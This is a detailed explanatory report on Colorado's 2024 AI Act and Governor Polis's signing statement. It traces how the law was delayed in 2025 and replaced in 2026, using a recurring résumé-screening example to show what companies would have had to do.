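# Jared Polis's 2024 signing statement on the Colorado AI Act and what became of its expectations

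## May and June 2024: the law Polis signed and the changes he asked for

On 17 May 2024 Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), the first broad US state law on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. He also sent legislators a signing statement, a letter that explains why a governor signed a bill but has no legal force. Polis wrote that he was signing "with reservations". He asked the legislature to improve the law before it took effect on 1 February 2026, and he asked Congress to replace state rules with a national one (preemption).

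The 2024 Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it in 2025, and in May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026).

### Who would have had to do what

The 2024 Act put duties on developers, the companies that build or substantially modify AI systems, and on deployers, the companies and other bodies that use those systems to make decisions about people. Most of the duties concerned only high-risk AI systems, those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a consequential decision as one with a material effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets schooling, employment, a financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance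 or legal help. An AI output was a "substantial factor" if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so leaving the final decision to a person did not by itself exempt a company from the law.

The law's central requirement was that developers and deployers use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors someone on the basis of age, race, disability, sex or another protected trait. The word "impact" was important in the dispute that followed because a system can have a discriminatory impact that nobody intended. But a company that took reasonable precautions would not have breached its duty merely because its system produced a biased outcome.

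The rest of the law mostly spelled out how to show such care. A company that met the requirements earned a rebuttable presumption that it had been careful, so the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. Developers had to give their customers documentation on training data, known limitations and testing for discrimination. They also had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and warn the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had probably discriminated.

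Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, which gave individuals no right to sue under it. Violations fell under Colorado's consumer protection statute and carried a civil penalty of up to $20,000 each, as the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* noted. A company had a defense if it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise followed a recognized risk-management framework. Many insurers and banks already subject to comparable rules counted as compliant.

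### A résumé-screening tool at a firm of 200

Suppose a Denver firm with 200 employees buys software that scores résumés, and its recruiter interviews only the applicants with the highest scores. The score is a basis for deciding who gets an employment opportunity, so on the ordinary reading the tool is a high-risk system. The vendor is the developer and the firm is the deployer.

From 1 February 2026, the firm would have needed a written risk-management program that named the people and procedures it used to find and reduce discrimination. The program had to be reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The firm or a contractor would also have had to complete an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, inputs, outputs and measured performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination,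 and the steps taken against that risk. The assessment had to be repeated at least once a year, and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. A separate annual review had to check that the tool was not discriminating. The firm would also have had to publish on its website a summary of the high-risk systems it used and how it managed their risks.

Before making a decision, the firm had to tell each applicant that it was using the tool, describe the tool in plain language and, where Colorado's privacy law applied, explain the right to opt out of profiling. If it turned an applicant down, it had to give the principal reasons, including how much the score had contributed and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

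Suppose the annual review showed that the software marked down gaps in employment and so rejected more women than men with similar qualifications, though nobody at the firm intended this. If the disparity amounted to unlawful discrimination, the firm would have had at most 90 days from discovering it to notify the attorney general. Whether the firm had also broken its duty of care would have depended on what it could have foreseen and what it had done about it.

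The law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from the risk program, the impact assessment, the annual review and the website summary, provided that they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended and passed on the developer's impact assessment to consumers. A firm of 40 that used the same software and met these conditions would still have had to use reasonable care and give applicants the notice, the reasons and the appeal.

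The Act excluded systems intended for a "narrow procedural task" from its definition of high-risk systems but did not define that phrase, so the scope of the exclusion was uncertain. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy organization, warned that companies might argue that screening out résumés was such a task.

### Four weeks in the legislature

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, wrote the bill in tandem with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator. They meant their twin bills to serve as a framework for other states or the federal government, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, then threatened a veto. The Connecticut Senate had already passed Maroney's bill, but the House never voted on it, and it died one day before Colorado's passed, according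 to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. That left Rodriguez to either drop his bill or let Colorado go first alone.

The bill passed the legislature in four weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that it was introduced on 10 April and first passed the Senate on 3 May, by 23 votes to 11. On 8 May, the last day of the session, the House passed it 41 to 22 and the Senate approved the amended text 28 to 7. About half a dozen House Democrats joined most Republicans in voting no. Six Republicans and one Democrat opposed the bill in the final Senate vote.

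The executive branch was divided over the bill. Polis's administration had asked Rodriguez to turn it into a task force, as The Sum & Substance reported, while the attorney general's office testified that the guardrails were too weak. Colorado enacted the law and also passed a companion measure, House Bill 24-1468, which enlarged an existing legislative task force on AI from 15 to 17 members and widened its remit to cover bias. A year later, Attorney General Phil Weiser was more concerned about haste than weak guardrails. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) told legislators that the 2024 bill had moved quickly and would have benefited from more reflection and feedback.

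Industry groups wanted a veto. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, wrote to Polis on 10 May that the bill's "extensive disclosure requirements" would stifle innovation. Polis vetoed six bills on the day he signed the 2024 Act, according to the press release in InsuranceNewsNet's *Colo. Gov. Polis Takes Action on Bills* (2024). He signed the Act administratively, without a ceremony.

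### The signing statement

Polis's most specific objection was about intent. He wrote that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, but this bill departed from that practice by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He encouraged the legislature to reexamine this approach before the law took effect in 2026. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* quoted the passage in full.

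Polis's premise that discrimination law generally targets intentional conduct is weaker than he suggested. Since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, federal employment law has covered hiring practices that screen out a protected group without a sound business reason, regardless of the employer's intent. The 2024 Act covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, and it required reasonable care. The obligation to look for discrimination in advance and keep a written record of the search was arguably the new part.

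Polis's criticism of the paperwork was better founded. He wrote that the law created "a complex compliance regime" for all developers and deployers of AI doing business in the state, with only "narrow exceptions for small deployers". The résumé example supports his point about complexity, but "all" is an overstatement. As the law firm Mayer Brown's *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill* (2024) pointed out, nearly all of the obligations applied to high-risk systems. For other systems, the main requirement was to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious.

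His third worry was that a patchwork of state rules could "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". He wrote that protecting consumers from discrimination was therefore "better considered and applied by the federal government", which could preempt the states' varied burdens and put companies in every state on the same footing. Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law* quoted the passage at length. This was an unusual position for a governor to take on a bill he was signing, since Congress would have had to override the bill to do what he wanted.

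Because of these objections, Polis encouraged the bill's sponsors to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect", The Hill reported. He wanted industry leaders and other interested parties to spend the next two years fine-tuning the provisions so that the law would not hamper new technology in Colorado. (The Act allowed about twenty and a half months, with one full regular legislative session, in 2025.) If the federal government did not preempt the law with "a needed cohesive federal approach", he wanted legislators to amend it to fit "evidence based findings and recommendations", a phrase quoted in Seyfarth's *Colorado Governor Signs Broad AI Bill Regulating Employment Decisions* (2024).

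Polis justified signing the bill by saying that its guardrails, the limitations in the final version and the long timeline were together "adequate". He credited the sponsors' aim of preventing discrimination and hoped that the law "furthers the conversation, especially at the national level", as Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. The timeline was probably his main reason. Earlier in May, he had told reporters that he was comfortable with the bill because it would start late enough to leave, he was confident, "ample time" for any improvements it needed (The Colorado Sun, 2024).

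### What can be checked, and by when

That remark to reporters is the nearest Polis came to a forecast. In the statement itself he made only weak claims, warning of what the law "may" do to the industry and what a patchwork "can" do to competition, and he gave no probabilities. Most of the statement consists of requests, which don't count as failed predictions if nobody granted them.

He also assumed that the law would take effect in 2026 and that people who set out to improve it would loosen it, although many of its supporters wanted it stricter. He pictured federal preemption as both clearing away state rules and taking over consumer protection. A federal ban on state AI laws with nothing in their place would only clear away the state rules.

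| What Polis expected or asked for | Kind of claim | Deadline | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There will be ample time for any needed improvements | Prediction | Before the Act becomes effective | Whether the legislature passes them in time |
| Sponsors "significantly improve" the Act | Request | Before it takes effect | A new law, plus a judgment on whether it is better |
| Legislators reexamine liability regardless of intent | Request | Before the Act takes effect in 2026 | A serious debate, on a weak reading; changed text, on a strong one |
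| The federal government preempts state rules with a cohesive approach | Request | None | A federal law that displaces state rules and puts a standard in their place |
| Failing that, legislators amend the Act to fit the evidence | Conditional request | None of its own | Amendments that follow from findings, such as a task force's |
| The Act furthers the national conversation | Hope | None | Almost anything, so it is a poor test |

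The law's duties never began, so nobody could test the worry that it would hamper innovation, and the table leaves that worry out. At most, one could ask whether the prospect of those duties drove companies away, which is a different claim.

The General Assembly's bill page lists 17 May 2024 as the effective date because the bill became law on signature. When Polis wrote of the Act taking effect, he meant 1 February 2026, when its duties were due to begin. In May 2024, "before it takes effect" and "before February 2026" therefore referred to the same deadline.

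Postponing the law separates two deadlines for revising it: the date it takes effect and the original date in February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators moved the start to 30 June 2026 and, as Government Technology reported, changed nothing else in the law. A rewrite in March 2026 would then meet the first deadline but miss the second, whereas without the postponement it would miss both. The legislature can keep extending the first deadline by postponing the law again, but the February date stays fixed.

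Polis's words fit the looser test, because both his statement and his remark to reporters tied improvement to the law's taking effect, not specifically to 1 February. But he was confident because he thought the time between May 2024 and February 2026 was "ample". If the legislature needed an extension, he was wrong about that, even if the changes came before the law's duties took effect.

### First reactions

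Many people in Colorado's technology industry shared the governor's reservations but opposed signing the bill. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, had written to him the day before, calling the lawmaking "rushed" and arguing that the definition of AI could cover all software. It also argued that people could appeal any decision they disliked, because a rejected applicant cannot know whether discrimination played a part. The Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group, with about 1,450 members, remained opposed, though its founder, Dan Murray, told The Colorado Sun that he hoped legislators would work with local startups over the next year or two.

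Logan Cerkovnik runs the Denver startup Thumper.ai, which planned to offer general-purpose large language models. He asked Colorado Newsline whether he should block banks from uploading loan applications to them, in case he was later held liable for a customer's misuse. Ruthie Barko of the trade group TechNet worried that the long delay before the law took effect would not help if Congress failed to act, because Colorado would still be regulating alone.

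Industry was divided over the law. Workday, which sells human-resources software, congratulated Polis on it but agreed with him that it could be improved. The company had helped shape Connecticut's bill, which Rodriguez drew on, but said it had not engaged with Colorado's lawmakers.

The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* gave the most enthusiastic reading of the statement. R Street, a free-market think tank, agreed with nearly all of it and thought it read like a veto notice. It argued that regulators should first apply existing discrimination law to actual cases of harm, and that mandatory impact assessments would burden small and open-source developers most. It called the plea to Congress perhaps the most remarkable part. Seyfarth's lawyers doubted that Congress would act on it soon, noting that a bipartisan Senate working group's 31-page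 AI roadmap, published two days before the signing, made no specific proposal on employment.

Supporters also wanted the law changed before it took effect, but they wanted it made stricter. Consumer Reports applauded Polis for signing it and asked legislators to close the "narrow procedural task" loophole, cut back the protection for trade secrets and strengthen enforcement. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, thought the small-business exemption, which Polis had called narrow, was "way too broad". The call to "improve the law" had wide support in May 2024 partly because people meant incompatible things by it.

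### The letter of 13 June

Less than four weeks after the signing, Polis settled which meaning he had in mind, and he had company. On 13 June he, Weiser and Rodriguez published an open letter to "innovators, consumers, and all those interested in the AI space". Colorado businesses, they wrote, had warned since the signing that a broad definition of AI, together with proactive disclosure, could bring prohibitive costs, lost jobs and trouble raising capital. The three undertook to start revising the law at once, ahead of the 2025 session and alongside the task force. They named five areas of change:

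1. They would narrow the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones, in line with federal measures and with other states that have large technology sectors.
2. They would focus regulation on developers and spare smaller companies that merely use AI inside software bought from someone else.
3. They would replace proactive disclosure with traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact.
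4. They would make clear that a consumer's right of appeal means taking a complaint to the attorney general. Consumers could also go to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission.
5. They would consider other ways to make the state welcoming to innovation while preventing discrimination, especially for early-stage companies.

For the firm with the résumé software, these changes would have removed much of what was distinctive in the law. The third change would probably have ended the website summary and perhaps the notices to applicants. Under the fourth, a rejected applicant could no longer have asked the firm for a human review and would have had to persuade a state office to investigate. The second might have relieved the firm of most of its remaining duties, depending on whether its 200 employees made it a small business. The first four changes are concrete enough to compare with a later statute,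 but the fifth is too vague.

The list does not include liability regardless of intent, the objection Polis had stated most precisely in May. The letter gives no reason. Perhaps he had dropped the objection, or perhaps Rodriguez and Weiser would not sign a letter that included it. Their signatures are notable because Rodriguez had pushed the bill through against the administration's wishes and Weiser's office had testified that it was too weak. The three could promise only their own efforts, since any change needed a majority in both chambers.

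They repeated Polis's position on national regulation, writing that Colorado's law was a signal to Washington that states wanted a national framework and that they did not mean it to become one of 50 separate regimes. They would try to keep the law consistent with what other states adopted, and were open to delaying it for that purpose. So by mid-June 2024, the law's chief sponsor and the official who would enforce it had joined Polis in treating the February 2026 effective date as movable.

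## 2025: the failed rewrite and the delay to June 2026

The June 2024 letter had promised a revision in the 2025 session, and the legislature's AI task force, which operated under House Bill 24-1468, was responsible for the preparatory work. Rodriguez chaired it, and Representative Brianna Titone, the 2024 Act's House sponsor, was vice chair. Its members included the heads of the Colorado Technology Association and the state Chamber of Commerce, as well as advocates from Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation. The task force met six times between August 2024 and the end of January 2025.

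### What the task force could not settle

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) grouped the proposed changes by how close the members were to agreement. The members apparently agreed on only a "handful of relatively minor" changes, which the report did not list. On other points, they accepted that a complaint was valid but disagreed about how to fix it. These points included how to define a consequential decision more precisely, which technologies to exempt, what documentation developers must give their customers, and when a company must do an impact assessment.

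Polis's objection about intent was harder to resolve because it was tied to other disputes. The task force thought that agreement on the definition of algorithmic discrimination might depend on what developers and deployers had to do to prevent it, and on how the state would enforce those duties. The members were deadlocked on those questions, including whether to keep the duty of care or replace it with something stricter or looser.

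They also could not agree on the "substantial factor" test, the small-business exemption, trade secrets, the consumer's right of appeal, or whether companies should get a chance to fix a violation before the attorney general acted. In their letter, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had committed to changing the law's scope, its burden on smaller companies and the right of appeal.

The task force made no substantive recommendation on any of these points and advised everyone to keep talking. Byte Back, a legal newsletter, reported that the members had split into a public-interest coalition and an industry one, and were still deeply divided at the final hearing. Legislators had none of the "findings and recommendations" that Polis wanted them to follow on the questions he cared about most.

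### Senate Bill 25-318

Rodriguez introduced his rewrite on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have removed developers' and deployers' duties to use reasonable care and to report discrimination to the attorney general. It redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of an existing anti-discrimination law, and named six such laws, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This definition was narrower than the 2024 one but still covered some unintended effects, because federal employment law already does.

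Most of the relief would have come through exemptions. The rewrite would have raised the size limit for the small-deployer exemption from 50 employees to 500 in January 2027, then lowered it to 250 in April 2028 and to 100 a year later. A separate schedule for hiring software would have exempted employers of any size until the spring of 2027 and, starting in April 2030, only those with fewer than 15 employees.

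The Denver firm with 200 employees and a résumé-scoring tool would have been exempt from all the deployer duties until spring 2030, as long as it used the tool as intended and passed on the vendor's impact assessment. After that, it would have needed a risk program and its own impact assessment only if its recruiter followed the scores without meaningful review. A rejected applicant could not have appealed once someone else had taken the job.

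The bill would have exempted young developers from some disclosures if they had raised less than $10 million from investors, had less than $5 million in annual revenue, and had customers who used the product for few enough consequential decisions. It would also have exempted developers who released their model weights openly and, from 2027, many who did not market their systems for consequential decisions. This would have partly addressed Denver founder Logan Cerkovnik's concern about customers misusing his models.

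In other places the bill was stricter than the law it amended. It would have required impact assessments to cover possible violations of labor law, unfair trade practices and barriers for disabled people, and consumer notices to name the system and its developer. It would also have barred a company from making these decisions with a system it could not describe accurately. Most duties would have started on 1 January 2027, but the consumer notices would have been due on 1 May 2026, eight months before the attorney general could have enforced them.

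The bill reached the Senate's business committee on 5 May, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) lists no witness in favor of it. The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association wanted amendments, and the AFL-CIO was neutral.

Technology companies fought the bill even though it would have reduced their obligations, partly because it was rushed. Seth Sternberg, a technology executive who had sat on the task force, called it "a last minute, poorly executed patch", The Colorado Sun reported. Jenifer Waller of the bankers' association objected to how the bill treated anti-fraud systems, which it exempted unless they made a consequential decision. Because the bill's wording now covered the denial of a good or service, she argued, banks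 would have to notify a customer every time they declined a suspicious card payment.

Rodriguez and the technology association also disagreed about when the law should start. He was planning an amendment to move the date from February to 14 April 2026, while the association wanted the end of 2026. When he asked the association's president, Brittany Morris Saunders, whether the bill was at least an improvement, she replied that if her board had thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill. Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO told the committee that industry had received 90% of what it wanted and still could not agree internally.

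Weiser, who would have had to enforce the bill, also opposed it. In written testimony, he called it "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it in the time left. He wanted to require impact assessments from developers rather than from the many organizations that only use AI, and warned that policing all those deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

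Rodriguez then asked the committee to postpone his own bill indefinitely, which kills a bill in Colorado. It agreed by 5 votes to 2.

### The letter of 5 May and the midnight deadline

The bill's failure appeared to catch Polis off guard. Later that day he sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the 2024 Act until January 2027. His co-signers, all Democrats, were Weiser, US Senator Michael Bennet, US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, and Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston. They wrote that "it is clear that more time is needed", though a year earlier Polis had been confident that the long period before the Act took effect would leave "ample time".

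It was already too late to start a new bill, so on the evening of 6 May Representative William Lindstedt tried to attach the delay to Senate Bill 322, an unrelated measure about the attorney general's office. The House had to pass it by midnight to leave time for the remaining votes on the session's last day. According to Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025), the majority leader limited debate to an hour and then called for a vote, but the House refused. Titone took the microphone and talked until midnight. Senate Bill 322 died along with the amendment, and legislators adjourned the next day without changing or postponing the law.

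### August: the AI law in a budget session

A federal tax law gave Polis another chance to get the 2024 Act changed. On 6 August he ordered legislators back to Denver for a special session starting on 21 August, mainly to close a projected $783 million deficit that he attributed to the tax changes Congress had passed in July. A special session may deal only with the subjects the governor lists, and Polis listed the Act as a cost. In his order, printed in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), he put the cost of implementing it across state agencies at nearly $5 million a year. That is less than 1% of the deficit, so the budget hardly explains why he listed the Act. He also gave a more convincing reason, which was that the promised changes "haven't happened yet and time is running short".

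Rodriguez did not want the subject there. He had been ready to work on it all summer, he said, but for the regular session in January. Legislators nevertheless put forward four different amendments to the Act, by the count of the law firm Reed Smith (2025). Three of the bills were:

- **Senate Bill 25B-004**, from Rodriguez, Titone and Representative Jennifer Bacon, which would have replaced the 2024 Act with a slimmer law centered on disclosure.
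- **House Bill 25B-1008**, which Representative Michael Carter ran with industry support and a bipartisan group behind it. Its backers came to seek a start in October 2026.
- **Senate Bill 25B-008**, from Senator Mark Baisley, which a committee killed on the first day. When Baisley offered a measure of nearly the same name as a floor amendment, it would have repealed the 2024 Act and declared that existing discrimination law applies whatever technology a company uses. Developers would have been liable only for intentional or knowing conduct. The Senate rejected it by 22 votes to 13.

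Baisley's amendment came closest to what Polis had said about intent in 2024, at least for developers. Rodriguez's bill had the broadest support at its first hearing, where AARP, the ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports, the AFL-CIO and disability groups testified for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025). Business groups and the governor's technology office asked for changes.

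By Sunday 24 August Rodriguez believed he had a deal. The Alamosa Citizen (2025) reported that it would have simplified the disclosures further, let consumers correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. The deal fell through because of the liability change.

An amendment that Rodriguez offered that Sunday would have made a developer jointly and severally liable when a deployer broke the law by using the developer's system. A person who won a claim could have collected the full sum from either company, and that company could have recovered a share from the other according to fault. The developer would have been liable only if the deployer had used the system for its advertised purpose, in a way the developer could reasonably anticipate, and had not materially altered the output with its own data and judgment.

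If the Denver firm's software had led it to reject women unlawfully, an applicant who won a discrimination case against the firm could have collected the full award from the vendor. Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 Act, but this clause covered violations of law in general, so it would probably have exposed vendors to private lawsuits under older statutes. Technology leaders warned that no other state had such a provision and that AI development would leave Colorado, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*.

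The Senate removed the amendment the same day, on Rodriguez's motion and without a dissenting vote. Business Law Today judged that this came too late to save the compromise, and the dispute over liability continued into Monday. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together but that "big tech" disliked the liability. Opposition was wider than he suggested, because the Colorado Chamber of Commerce also attacked the liability plan, saying it would raise legal risks for all businesses. Both sides agreed that they had split over liability.

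On Monday afternoon Rodriguez gave up and replaced the text of his bill with a list of date changes, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Titone took her name off the bill that night. According to The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025), the House briefly favored 1 October. It then accepted the Senate's date.

| Date in August 2025 | Step for Senate Bill 25B-004 | Vote |
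| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | Senate business committee advances the rewrite | 4–3 |
| 24 | Senate Appropriations Committee advances it | 4–3 |
| 24 | Senate removes the joint-liability amendment | 35–0 |
| 25 | Senate replaces the text with a change of date | 34–0 |
| 25 | Senate passes the bill | 32–2 |
| 25 | House Appropriations Committee advances it | 8–3 |
| 26 | House passes it | 48–14 |
| 26 | Senate passes the House's version | 29–3 |
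| 28 | Polis signs it | n/a |

All three senators who opposed the bill in the final vote were Democrats, as were 12 of the 14 House opponents, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

### Who gained from waiting

The strongest practical case for delay came from organizations that would have had to comply in February. Groups representing school boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply. Jonathan Singer, a policy director at the Boulder Chamber, had talked with businesses that were pausing expansions or considering leaving the state, though this is secondhand evidence from an interested party. Senator Jeff Bridges argued that talks were finally working and that he had seen more progress in two and a half days than in the previous two and a half years. Before the session, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that one group critical of the law hoped it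 would disappear altogether, not just be delayed.

Opponents of delay thought more time would weaken the incentive to compromise. A coalition of more than 50 civil-society groups said a delay would reward "intransigence" in the negotiations and leave people unprotected in the meantime, according to Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation* (2025). Forseth had made the second point in May, saying employers were already using AI on workers who did not know it. Titone proposed a start in May 2026, which left time for another attempt at a rewrite but was soon enough, she argued, to keep everyone bargaining in good faith (Kiowa County Press).

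The events of 2025 lend the coalition's argument some support. A company that expects the unamended law to take effect in February has good reason to accept a milder one, even if it is badly drafted, while a company that expects a postponement can hold out for better terms. The technology association opposed the milder bill in May while asking for a delay, which it got in August. But the bill's bad drafting and nine-day timetable could explain that opposition equally well, and Weiser, who had no commercial stake, had reached a similar view.

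Polis convened a working group in October 2025 to try again, and the next regular session opened on 14 January 2026. It was Rodriguez's last session, because he reached his term limit that year. Legislators had already moved the Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 without changing its duties. The Denver firm therefore had nothing to do on 1 February, but it still had to comply with all of the 2024 Act's requirements by 30 June.

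## 2026: the lawsuit, the repeal and the replacement law

The working group that Polis convened in October 2025 produced a complete bill, which the legislature's task force had not done. The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's *Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), a draft dated March, proposed to repeal and replace the 2024 Act's provisions. Employers would no longer have needed risk-management policies, impact assessments or annual reviews, and would not have had to report discrimination to the state, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Takes a Major Step Towards Rewriting Its AI Law*. Boudjalis explained in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* that the remaining requirements were mostly disclosure, along with human review and record-keeping.

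The task force had been unable to define algorithmic discrimination partly because the definition depended on what companies would have to do about it. Once most of those duties were removed, the definition mattered much less, and the law that passed does not include one.

### x.AI v. Weiser

On 9 April 2026, before legislators had introduced a replacement bill, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Attorney General Weiser in federal court. The company challenged the 2024 Act on constitutional grounds and sought an injunction against its enforcement. The US Justice Department intervened on 24 April. The Trump administration had already opposed state AI laws in a December 2025 executive order.

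On 27 April the court paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Weiser. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the order, which bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or opening an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming motion for a preliminary injunction. xAI had 28 days from the enactment of a replacement law to file that motion, so the deadline was 11 June. Because both sides had agreed to the stay, the court did not have to decide whether any of xAI's claims were sound.

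The stay also covers the 2026 Act, because it applies to the 2024 Act "or any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205 enacted during this legislative session". On 3 December, the recruiting writer Staney (2026) reported in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that enforcement was still on hold.

The stay does not change the date the new duties begin, and it binds only the attorney general, so people can still sue under older discrimination statutes. But besides postponing enforcement, the stay also covers what companies do before a ruling. If a company ignored the new law in January 2027 and the court had not yet ruled, the attorney general apparently could not enforce the law against it for that month, even if the state later won.

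The working group published its draft weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit does not explain the new law's form, though it may have added urgency. Davis Wright Tremaine counted the suit among the reasons for the rewrite.

### Passage and signing

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act) on 1 May, again very late in the session. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed it 34 to 1 on 7 May and the House passed it 57 to 6 two days later. The Senate accepted the House's changes on 12 May, again by 34 to 1. The Senate business committee, which had split 4 to 3 over the rewrite of August 2025, approved this one 5 to 0.

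The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the replacement law, lists Baisley, Carter, Lindstedt and Titone among its sponsors, who came from every side of the 2025 fight. Baisley had tried to repeal the 2024 Act, and Carter had run the bill that industry supported. Lindstedt, a senator by 2026, had made the midnight proposal to delay the Act, which Titone blocked with a filibuster.

Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May. Rodriguez conceded that the 2024 law "was pretty aggressive" and that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Coleman recalled applying for a job under the name Rashad and hearing nothing, then getting the same job two weeks later under the name James. Speaking that day about another bill, on regular reviews of state agencies' rules, Polis said he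 wanted "the minimum amount of regulation to achieve the best outcome".

The 2026 Act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. On 8 June, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still wrongly described 30 June as the country's first real AI enforcement deadline. Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* noted, and the court order barred him from doing so anyway.

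The repeal also does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The 2024 text therefore remained law after 30 June and, read literally, its duties began that day. But only the attorney general could have enforced them, and he was unable to, so in practice the 2024 Act never took effect.

### What the 2026 Act covers

The new law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. It need not be AI. The list of consequential decisions is close to the old law's, but it no longer includes legal help and now expressly covers pay.

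Most duties apply only if the output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Under the 2024 Act, an output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the result.

Several exclusions address complaints from the previous two years. The exclusion for fraud prevention addresses the bankers' worry about suspicious card payments. The law also excludes a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. This should reassure Logan Cerkovnik, the Denver founder who feared liability for customers' misuse of his models. The law keeps the exclusion for "narrow procedural tasks", but software that scores résumés can no longer easily qualify, because the task must not generate a prediction or inference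 about a person or materially influence the decision.

Developers must give their customers documentation on intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations and how to review the output. They must also tell customers about material updates. They no longer have to publish a summary of their systems or warn the attorney general about discrimination.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must first send it a notice and allow 60 days to fix it. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement expires at the start of 2030. Weiser had warned in 2025 that policing deployers would be hard. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

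### The compromise on liability

The August 2025 deal failed over liability. The 2026 Act drops the joint liability Rodriguez proposed then and divides liability by fault. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000 in a discrimination case, and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the employer and 40% to the software vendor. The employer owes $60,000 and the vendor $40,000, unless existing law already makes them jointly liable. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may never collect the $40,000.

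The vendor is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. In return, the law expressly states that developers can be liable under state discrimination law. It also generally voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, including terms that a vendor with a strong bargaining position might impose on its customers.

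### The résumé tool again

The Denver firm with 200 employees still interviews only the applicants with the highest scores. The score affects who gets an interview, so the law applies even though a recruiter makes the final choice.

Before using the tool, the firm must tell applicants about it and how to learn more. A prominent notice or link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of turning someone down, the firm must explain in plain language the decision and the score's role in it. It must also explain the applicant's rights and how to request further details, such as the tool's name and developer and the types and sources of data the tool used.

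The applicant can then have factual errors in the data corrected, but not the score itself, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence (here, presumably, the résumé), and may not simply default to the score. The firm must keep records for at least three years.

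The change is greatest where the software marks down gaps in employment and so rejects more women than men. Under the 2024 Act, the firm's annual review was meant to catch this, and the firm might then have had to report it. The 2026 Act requires no such review. A woman rejected by the software can correct a wrong date, but her employment gap is real, so there may be nothing to correct. A human reviewer might disregard the gap and interview her, but that would not help applicants who never asked for human review.

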